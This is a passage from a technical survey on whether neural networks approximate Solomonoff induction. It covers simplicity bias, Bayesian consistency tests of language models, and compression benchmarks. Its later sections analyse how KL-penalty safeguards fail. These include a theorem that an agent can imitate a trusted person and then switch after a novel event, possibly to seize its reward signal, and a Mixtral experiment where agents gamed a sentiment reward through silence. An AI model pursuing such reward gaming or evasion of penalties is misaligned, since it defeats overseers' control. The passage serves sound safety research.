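The exact mixture cannot explain why a network learns ridge regression instead of a better-fitting list, or what the network predicts after histories that never occurred in training. One possible explanation is a bias toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in untrained networks.

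Mingard and colleagues used ten-layer networks that take seven bits and answer yes or no. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. They estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when the table of 128 answers repeats patterns.

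To test whether the bias affects learning, they weakened it in some networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They then trained the strongly and weakly biased networks on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half. The training half is compatible with $2^{64}$ functions, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the rest. On simple target functions, the strongly biased networks made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. On very complex targets, both did poorly.

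Even the weakened networks were about $10^{25}$ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. They still mostly computed complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity and the probability of each function fell too slowly to offset that growth. In the strongly biased networks, the fall in probability nearly cancelled the growth in number, so every level of complexity was about equally likely.

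These are probabilities before training, and gradient descent could override them. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites evidence that it usually does not. Across many data sets and architectures, gradient descent found a given function with roughly the same probability as a Bayesian learner starting from this prior, though parity is a known exception.

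Such a bias might explain the regression results, because the list predictor for 32,768 sets has to store 262,144 coefficients, while ridge regression is a single formula that stores none. But Mingard and colleagues tested classifiers on tiny inputs, and nobody has shown that transformers trained on sequences have the same bias.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, as Sterkenburg points out, a string is simple only relative to some way of describing it. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which eases this concern, but all such measures reflect human choices about what counts as a pattern. Second, Sterkenburg objects that reliability comes from dominance, so a network can prefer simple functions and still be unable to learn most sources.

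In the experiments with longer sequences, the transformers learned the rule almost perfectly but failed to keep applying it after symbol 256, even though that was the simplest way to continue. If they do prefer simplicity, that preference evidently does not apply to rules as a person would state them. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* lists a related open question, which is whether large models' success on new tasks comes from broad training data or from the biases of their architecture.

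### Measuring the error one source at a time

The experiments with exact answers mostly test the Gibbs argument, and they largely confirm it at the training length. Where researchers have also measured the gap, as with the switching coins, Li and Teng's average-case bound guarantees that the excess error over the whole mixture is small. The regression experiments test the condition that training finds the minimum, which can fail.

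None of these experiments tests the $\eta/w$ bound on the error for a single source. Grau-Moya and colleagues come closest, because they report regret on the context-tree data separately for each tree depth. The larger networks did about equally well at every depth and did worst on contexts of medium length, while the smaller ones did well only on shallow trees. This suggests that larger networks do not simply fail on rare sources, but depth is a poor substitute for prior weight. Trees of depth three have weights ranging from $2^{-7}$ down to $2^{-15}$, so the average regret at that depth mostly reflects the more common trees.

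Context trees would allow a direct test, because every tree has a known weight and CTW gives the exact mixture's loss on any sequence. The table shows what such a test would involve for four particular trees, with 64 million training sequences, 6,000 random test sequences and an assumed gap of 0.01 bits:

| Tree | Prior weight | Expected training sequences | Expected test sequences | $\eta/w$ in bits |
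|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 1/2 | 32 million | 3,000 | 0.02 |
| One split | 1/8 | 8 million | 750 | 0.08 |
| Three splits, depth three | 1/128 | 500,000 | 47 | 1.3 |
| Seven splits, depth three | 1/32,768 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 328 |

A random test set would probably contain no sequence from the last tree, so the researchers would have to generate some deliberately, which their software could easily do. Random guessing loses only 256 bits on a sequence of this length, so the bound allows the network to fail completely on that tree despite about 2,000 training examples. If the network's excess loss over CTW were small there, its errors would be spread far more evenly than in the worst case. If the excess loss instead grew fourfold with each additional split, as $\eta/w$ does, the worst case would fairly describe real networks.

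## Measurements on language models trained on text

Researchers cannot measure a language model's approximation gap directly, because nobody can compute the exact mixture behind ordinary text. Instead, they check whether the model's predictions have a property that Bayesian predictions must have, compare the predictions with a mixture they chose themselves, or measure how well the model compresses data unlike its training text.

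### Predictions that should not drift

Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the next 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so every reordering of the results is equally probable. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Given only the first 50 results, the model should therefore make the same prediction for patient 51 as for patient 100.

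Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this requirement into a test. A predictor $\rho$ has the martingale property if, for every history and every $k$,

$$\rho(x_{n+1} = a \mid x_{1:n}) \;=\; \rho(x_{n+k} = a \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The right side averages over everything the model might generate in between. So if the model generates a continuation and then predicts again, the new prediction must equal the old one on average.

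After seven heads in ten tosses, the coin formula gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it then generates a head, its next prediction is 9/13, and if it generates a tail, 8/13. The average is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac23$, the same as before. This holds generally because each coin in the mixture gives a sequence a probability that depends only on the number of heads, so the mixture does too. Swapping toss $n+1$ with toss $n+k$ therefore doesn't change the sequence's probability, so the two tosses have the same predicted distribution.

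Falck and colleagues tested six language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Separate experiments used tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers from a normal distribution, and short text records of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. After each set of observations, the model generated many continuations. The researchers checked whether the average generated value shifted along the continuation, and whether each value was as strongly related to a much later value as to the next one. They applied the same sampling to an exact Bayesian predictor to find the range of results to expect by chance.

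After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within that range over continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. They left it more often over continuations of 100 tosses. On the normally distributed data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, and both models tested on the patient records also failed. Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank too slowly with more data in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

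### What a violation shows

However, an exact Bayesian can fail this test if its sources are not exchangeable. For example, a mixture might give weight 0.9 to a fair coin and 0.1 to a source that behaves like a fair coin for 60 tosses and then always produces heads. Given the first 50 tosses, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.5 for toss 51 and 0.55 for toss 61, and this drift is correct Bayesian prediction. Text is full of lists that end or change partway through, so even a perfect model of text might assign some probability to a list of coin tosses turning into something else.

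Falck and colleagues partly anticipated this. They suggest that a model may have a small chance of abandoning the task at each step. A 1% chance per step adds up to 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, so they mostly used short continuations and made their checks robust to outliers. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the models treat such prompts as a mixture of independent draws than against the broader claim that the models approximate some Bayesian mixture.

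*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* instead argues that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of the training objective, so the violations reveal an approximation gap and do not refute the theory. This is true, but every real model falls short of the optimum, so this argument alone could excuse any result. Long lists of coin tosses are also rare in text, so a model can make large errors on them even when its average gap is small.

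The reply can be tested, because if the gap causes the violations, they should shrink as a model's log loss on its training distribution falls. The existing comparison is inconclusive. The largest GPT-3 model followed the Bayesian pattern more closely than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but Falck and colleagues point out that the two newer models had also undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. This tuning does not minimise log loss on the original text, so the Gibbs argument does not cover the tuned models. A cleaner test would track a single model through pretraining and use prompts that resemble its training text.

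*Position* (2025) provides some support for the reply. It applied the same test to networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction on artificial data from a known prior. The networks' predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few generated values and then stopped drifting. A network can therefore show a small violation even if it has learned its Bayesian target fairly well.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer language models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, models with seven to eight billion weights, to answer the same question repeatedly, and read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. In an example with Llama 3.1, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The researchers could remove most of the drift either by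 starting the list of answers with five that the model had given independently or by fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

A model's predictions can settle without being accurate. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time when asked once, but 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long list without the independent answers at the start. They note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but not sufficient. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has the property exactly but never learns.

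### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

A more direct test is to give text models the kind of data on which Solomonoff induction should excel. In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist spent a week testing GPT-2, a series of text models from 2019, on 10,000 binary sequences from an approximate universal prior. The sequences came from a two-symbol version of the random programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues had used to train networks. GPT-2 received them as digits separated by commas, and the scoring ignored any probability it assigned to other tokens. The comparison included a small transformer trained on such sequences and several Markov models, which predict each bit from a fixed number of preceding bits.

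The specialised transformer had the lowest total log loss, by a small margin. All the GPT-2 models did far better than the Markov models, even though the GPT-2 models had not been trained for the task. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

The experimenter called the work rushed and listed several caveats. The specialised transformer had trained for 52,000 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original study, although its loss had almost stopped falling. Most sequences were short, so the totals mainly reflect the first few positions. The results also could not show whether GPT-2 approximates Solomonoff induction or does something else that happens to work on these sequences.

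The second possibility is serious. If irregular outputs are as rare here as in the original study, only about two of the 10,000 samples are irregular. A model could then do well by recognising a repeated pattern and continuing it, a skill that also helps in predicting text. The experiment could have refuted the idea that text models approximate Solomonoff induction and did not, but the test was not very hard to pass.

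### Newer models and exact mixtures

Two studies from 2026 compare much newer models with mixtures small enough to calculate exactly. Zenil and colleagues used 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 by repeating one digit, repeating a block of up to five digits, or calculating each digit from the previous one or two. Programs with shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. Describing "repeat 01" takes 6.17 bits, and describing the most complex rules takes 20.43.

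Zenil and colleagues tested dominance by comparing language models with the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code weight 0.10 needs at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits more than the code to encode any sequence. They tested 26 versions of open-weight models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and all exceeded this bound. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

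The threshold of 3.32 bits is too strict a test of Solomonoff induction. A universal mixture also includes the KT code, but its weight depends on the reference machine and could be far below 0.10, the weight that corresponds to 3.32 bits. With a weight of $2^{-40}$, the mixture's code length could exceed the KT code's by 40 bits, more than the median model's did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the bound with a larger constant.

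The model with the worst result did at least 90 bits worse than guessing uniformly among three digits, which loses 38 bits over 24 digits. A mixture can do this badly only if it gives uniform guessing a weight below $2^{-90}$, even though uniform guessing is one of the simplest predictors.

Whether a model's deficit stops growing matters more than how large it is after 24 digits. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the bound levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind the code, as a mixture would if it gave the code a weight between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$. The deficits of three others kept growing, roughly as a power of the number of digits $n$, between $n^{0.26}$ and $n^{0.59}$. If this growth continues, the average deficit per digit will still go to zero, but the total will eventually be too large for a mixture that gives the code any fixed positive weight.

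The format of the input affects these measurements. Zenil and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them, which in one model discarded up to 83% of the total probability. They also scored how closely each model's losses followed program length, on a scale where the exact mixture scores 0 and the KT code scores 1. As size increased, the score fell from 1.42 to 0.08 in one family of models, towards the mixture's score, but rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in another. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the first trend and moved one model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. They therefore draw no conclusion about the effect of size.

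*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) used a richer class, consisting of all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a five-instruction language with loops. In one task, a model sees examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it predicts a program's output one symbol at a time.

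The tests covered 105 model configurations, including open models with up to 675 billion weights and leading commercial systems. The best answered 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact mixture than a predictor that gives equal probability to 0, 1 and stopping. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the mixture's.

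The models had no information about which language had produced the data or how the researchers had weighted the programs. The distance therefore combines errors in updating with a difference in priors, as Ozelim and Zenil emphasise. The lack of improvement with size suggests that the priors are the main cause, because larger models should be closer to the researchers' mixture if approximation error were. Larger models may well approximate the mixture behind their training text more closely, but there is no reason to expect that mixture to match the researchers'.

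Ozelim and Zenil also used the regret bound for mixtures of deterministic programs to derive a test that does not depend on their choice of prior. In 86.7% of nearly 24,000 test sequences, a model lost more than 10 bits. A Bayesian mixture of such programs could lose that much only if its prior gave the true program a weight below one in 1,000. This rules out priors that strongly favour these programs, but a prior learned from text could easily give each of them less weight than that. The sequences ended by the ninth position, too early to show whether the losses would level off.

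The models also updated less steadily than the exact mixture. For every two tasks that a model began to solve after seeing another example, it stopped solving one that it had already solved. The exact mixture stopped solving one for every nine it began to solve, and it always solved that task again later.

### Text models as compressors of images and sound

A universal predictor should compress any data with computable structure, so some researchers test text models on images and sound. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews the best-known result, from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024). Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion weights, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and recorded speech to 21.0%. The specialised formats reached 61.7% for images (PNG) and 30.3% for speech (FLAC).

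These figures do not include the size of the model. At 16 bits per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. Leaving out the model's size is reasonable when measuring how well the trained model predicts, since Solomonoff's bound for a source does not include the predictor's own length either. But the weights may already contain much of the information needed to predict the data.

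In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to beat standard compressors even when their weights count towards the compressed size. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or combinations of these, and tested them on one gigabyte of new data of each kind. Networks with only millions of weights beat both general-purpose and specialised compressors. The best network compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. However, the networks generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training. For example, a network trained on text and images compressed audio poorly.

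Broad transfer would therefore have to appear between about 20 million weights, the largest size in that study, and the billions in Delétang and colleagues' models. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls this an open question and adds that the variety of training data may matter as well as model size.

A 2026 study suggests that the transfer to audio is also narrower than the Chinchilla result implied. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that earlier tests used only 8-bit speech, a lower quality than people normally store. They tested a Llama 2 text model with seven billion weights on twelve sets of recordings, and it beat FLAC on only one. The table gives the original size divided by the compressed size, so higher is better:

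| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2, trained on text | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Beethoven sonatas, 8-bit | 1.69 | 1.33 | 7.94 |
| Read speech, 16-bit | 1.74 | 1.64 | 2.11 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 1.63 | 1.07 | 1.48 |

The text model beat FLAC only on recordings that FLAC made larger. It compressed every set, so it found some structure in all of them, but a much smaller transformer trained on audio always compressed them more. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is a tenth the size of Chinchilla, so current models may do better. The text model also received the audio bytes as meaningless text, and a different conversion might have helped.

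Compressing audio worse than FLAC is not by itself evidence against a text model's universality. Long and colleagues tested Llama 2 on separate stretches of audio, each 1,024 samples long, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits per sample. At the average compression rates for read speech, Llama 2 needs about 570 bits more than FLAC for each stretch. Dominance allows a universal mixture to need as many extra bits if the shortest program for FLAC's method is at least 570 bits long, which is only about 70 characters of code. The mixture would need these extra bits only once over a long recording, whereas a text model that starts afresh with each stretch needs them every time.

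Good compression is not strong evidence of universality. Zenil and colleagues argue that a compressor can succeed by exploiting repetition and local patterns, without assigning weights to programs. In one of their experiments, context tree weighting had a much lower log loss on the next bit than a small transformer but was no better at continuing sequences generated by simple hidden rules. They propose comparing sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but whose shortest programs differ in length. A predictor that resembles Solomonoff induction should do better on the sequences with shorter programs.

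## What fails when the predictor is used to choose actions

Compression tests and the guarantees for Solomonoff induction both assume that a separate source generates the data and the predictor only assigns probabilities to it. This assumption fails when an agent acts by sampling from the predictor, because the predictor's outputs then become part of its input. It also fails when an optimiser searches for rewarding behaviour among the outputs to which the predictor assigns enough probability. Both uses can go wrong even if the predictor is the exact Solomonoff mixture.

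### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with sampling using a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The training sequences record which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The mixture has two equally weighted sources, one with the prize in box 1 and the other with it in box 2. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first source from 1/2 to 1, so the mixture predicts a prize with certainty. This is correct because the choice reveals what the expert knew.

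Suppose we now choose a box by sampling from the mixture's prediction of the expert's choice, which gives each box probability 1/2. If we draw box 1, the history looks exactly as if the expert had opened box 1, so the mixture again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Half the time the box holds the frog, to which the mixture assigned probability 0, so its log loss is infinite. This happens because both sources describe an informed expert and neither describes someone guessing, so the process that now produces the data lies outside the mixture. The same failure occurs even if the mixture is computed exactly.

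Feedback doesn't always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the mixture plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best. But the expert would choose machine 3 six times as often if it were the best, and the mixture counts its own choice as if the expert had made it. Playing a machine therefore always raises the probability the mixture assigns to that machine being the best. For machine 3, this probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after the loss, and would have risen to 9/11 after a win.

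In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the mixture played a wrong machine almost every time. In one of those two runs, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times.

### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy is to learn from an action's consequences but not from the action itself. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating a source's weight are

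$$\text{conditioning: } w_\nu\,\nu(a)\,\nu(o \mid a), \qquad\qquad \text{intervening: } w_\nu\,\nu(o \mid a),$$

each rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Intervening drops the factor $\nu(a)$, which measures how well the action fits the source. In the box game, picking box 1 then leaves both weights at 1/2, and the mixture correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2. With the slot machines, a loss on machine 3 lowers the probability that it is the best from 1/5 to 1/13. In all three simulated runs with this rule, the mixture was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

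This rule requires causal knowledge that the sequences do not contain. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the expert's recorded games would look the same, but conditioning would be the right way to update. Log loss on those recordings would be the same in both cases, so a network could match the mixture perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the rules.

Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead. The network picks an action, and the sequence continues from that action. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done, and the network's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, however many are collected. Once the network opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and another recording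 that starts with that box may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. Chatbots are also difficult to train this way because any word may come from either the user or the model, so the network must learn to treat each word both as the user's and as its own.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a theorem by Ortega about a universal mixture over records of actions and observations. If the mixture treats its own actions as interventions, the total divergence between its actions and the target behaviour is finite, so large deviations occur only finitely often. Nobody has tested this approach with trained networks. In principle, it requires only a modest extension to the training procedure, but also an environment or simulator that responds to the network's actions.

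The evidence of self-delusion in language models is indirect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had been less than 70% likely to make its eventual move, its preference always switched to the move named in the sentence. When that probability was 95% or more, its preference still switched in 62.5% of cases. The model's choices therefore depend on what its transcript asserts. But the researchers wrote the added sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how often models mislead themselves.

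*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* also reviews tests in which models could explain perfect tic-tac-toe play but played badly, and often didn't improve when shown more expert games. The researchers who ran them described a gap between knowing and doing, and did not attribute it specifically to self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be a small problem when observations reveal most of the hidden facts, as a long and detailed prompt might.

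### Penalising an agent for straying from a predictor

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the designers want, so the highest-scoring behaviour may be bad. A common safeguard for language models is to penalise the policy's KL divergence from a base policy, usually the pretrained model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

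$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an output with a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over an output with a reward of 0.

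The penalty looks like a good safeguard because it rules out any output to which the base policy gives zero probability. Limiting the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse. With a limit of 1%, the agent could, almost 1% of the time, do something the base policy would never do.

The safeguard is weaker when the base policy only imitates the policy that people trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this case. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. The imitator predicts the person very well, with a log loss of only 0.0014 bits per choice. But an agent that presses the button every time diverges from the imitator by about 10 bits per press, while its divergence from the trusted person is infinite. Training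 limits the divergence from the trusted policy to the imitator, but this doesn't limit the divergence from the agent to the trusted policy, which is what safety depends on.

### Why simple new behaviour stays cheap

A universal mixture makes some departures much cheaper than 10 bits per action. Cohen and colleagues consider a mixture $\xi$ that has observed a trusted person's actions and now serves as the base policy. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, with values between 0 and 1, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. When $E$ first happens, after a history $h$, let $v$ be any value below the highest expected utility then available. Their theorem says that some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ while satisfying

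$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr) + d.$$

As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program, and $d$ is a constant. The left side is the total divergence over all the agent's remaining actions, under worst-case observations. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions remain or on how the trusted person behaved.

The proof modifies every program in the mixture:

1. Take any program and add an instruction: once $E$ has happened, search for a policy with expected utility above $v$ and follow it. The addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the right side of the bound, so the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original.
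2. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of training data can change their relative weights.
3. When $E$ happens, the modified programs therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the same high-utility policy.
4. The mixture gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the divergence is less than $\Delta$ bits.

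Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also relies on hypotheses that past data cannot test, but it requires a badly chosen machine, whereas this theorem holds for every universal mixture. The theorem is consistent with the convergence theorems. If $\Delta$ is 50 and the trusted person carries on as usual after $E$, the modified programs add almost nothing to the mixture's loss. The mixture predicts the person accurately, but an optimiser can exploit the small probability that the mixture still assigns to other behaviour.

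An agent with a budget of 50 bits could imitate the trusted person without penalty until $E$ happens, then switch to the high-utility policy for the rest of its life. Spread over a million actions, 50 bits is only 0.00005 bits per action. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a policy could be catastrophic if the agent could earn nearly the maximum reward by taking control of the reward signal and was clever enough to see this. The theorem shows only that the penalty would not prevent such a policy.

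More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and there are always simple events that have not happened yet. One example is reaching the next step whose number is a power of two. Specifying that step takes about 4.3 bits plus a constant after a million steps, and about 4.9 bits plus the same constant after a billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some of those events may be far beyond any real agent's lifetime, but the next power of two arrives by the time the step count has doubled.

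The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ also depends on the history. Since $v$ can vary, we can round the product to a simple number. If the mixture's total log loss on the history is a million bits, describing that number takes roughly 20 bits for the order of magnitude, plus a few more to bring $v$ close to the best possible value. The term therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the history.

### Silence in a fine-tuned language model

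Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) in total over each 256-token conversation. They analysed three agents at each limit, after discarding one with the 10-nat limit that had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

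The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many such replies. The first few silences used most of the agents' budget, and further silence used almost none. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and those agents kept the conversation silent less reliably.

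GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens halved the average budget per token but did not make the behaviour more normal. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with a total budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

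A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they think the agents strayed further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event, and silence is a simple policy whether or not it earns the most reward. The experiment does show that an optimiser can push a trained network into a simple, lasting and unwanted pattern with only a small, one-time departure from the network's original predictions.

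Self-delusion helps explain why the penalty applies only once. Suppose a base policy gives weight $2^{-14}$ to a teacher who never speaks and the rest to one who always does. The agent's first silence incurs a penalty of 14 bits. The base policy then shifts all its weight to the teacher who never speaks, so later silences add no penalty. If it treated the agent's lines as interventions, which are not evidence about the teacher, each silence would add another 14 bits, for a total of 280 bits over twenty silences. Cohen and colleagues did not test a base policy of this kind.

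### How far an optimiser can shift the distribution

In Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem, $C$ limits how much more common a source can become after training. The lemma behind the theorem covers any new distribution that gives no sequence more than $C$ times its probability under the training mixture. The network's expected log loss on the new data then exceeds the minimum possible by at most

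$$1.58\,(\log_2 C + C\eta) \text{ bits}.$$

When the mixture plays the box game itself, the sequence "box 1, frog" becomes possible even though the mixture assigns it zero probability, so $C$ is infinite.

Optimising a policy can make $C$ very large. A policy that diverges from the mixture by $b$ bits has a $C$ of at least $2^b$, because the largest log ratio can't be smaller than the average one. If the divergence is 20 nats, $C$ is at least 485 million. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound is then at least 7.7 million bits, whereas guessing uniformly among Mixtral's 32,000 tokens loses only about 3,800 bits over 256 tokens. Limiting the divergence doesn't put an upper limit on $C$. With a limit of 10 bits, a policy can still put 1% of its probability on behaviour to which the mixture assigns a probability of about $2^{-1000}$.

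Approximation adds another weakness because, in practice, developers measure the penalty against the network, not the exact mixture. A network with a gap of 0.01 bits can give 0.69% of its total probability to sequences that the mixture rules out. Training barely discourages this, since those sequences never occur in the data. Yet an agent could produce only such sequences and incur a penalty of just 7.2 bits. Nobody knows whether real networks put that much probability on sequences that would also earn high reward, but if such sequences exist, an optimiser could find them.

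### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a base policy that never rates an action as more likely than the trusted person would. The policy keeps a set of plausible sources and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one plausible source sends a message with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, while another sends it with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.8. The policy then sends the message with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.1, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.7.

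A source is plausible if its current weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that source and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the source that describes the trusted person, that source stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the agent's divergence from the trusted person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. The budget then limits both divergences, and the agent never does anything the trusted person would never do.

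To get this protection for a source with weight $2^{-20}$ and a 1% risk of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below about one in 100 million, so the imitator must take even very unlikely sources into account. It asks for help less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But this would allow the probability to fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, in which case it would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely.

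Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to build such an imitator. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the plausible sources, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Ordinary training makes a network accurate on average, whereas this guarantee needs an inequality that holds for every action. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a very capable agent could achieve.

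### Predictors that include their own agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to self-delusion. Its agent uses one mixture to predict both its observations and its own actions, and it conditions on those actions. Each source in the mixture is a "universe" that contains the agent and its surroundings.

They argue that an agent's choice can be evidence about the world. If two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, one copy's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the other will cooperate too. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention ignores this evidence. Meulemans and colleagues add that current sequence models work by conditioning and don't easily allow interventions.

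The two positions are less opposed than they look, because conditioning keeps going wrong in the box game only if the mixture leaves out the process that is actually choosing. Consider a mixture that gives half its prior weight to an informed expert and half to someone who guesses, in a game played repeatedly with the prize hidden afresh each time. When box 1 is chosen in the first round, the mixture gives the prize a probability of 3/4, which is still too high. But the first time the chosen box contains a frog, that result rules out the informed expert, and from then on the mixture correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2.

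If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy, the merging theorem applies to both actions and observations. This condition is hard to meet because the agent computes its policy from the mixture, so adding that policy to the mixture changes the policy. An ordinary universal mixture does not contain agents that plan optimally with it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, which makes consistent predictions about programs that consult it, but no computer can run this predictor. An agent that used it could still have dogmatic beliefs. It may treat a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never depart from it.

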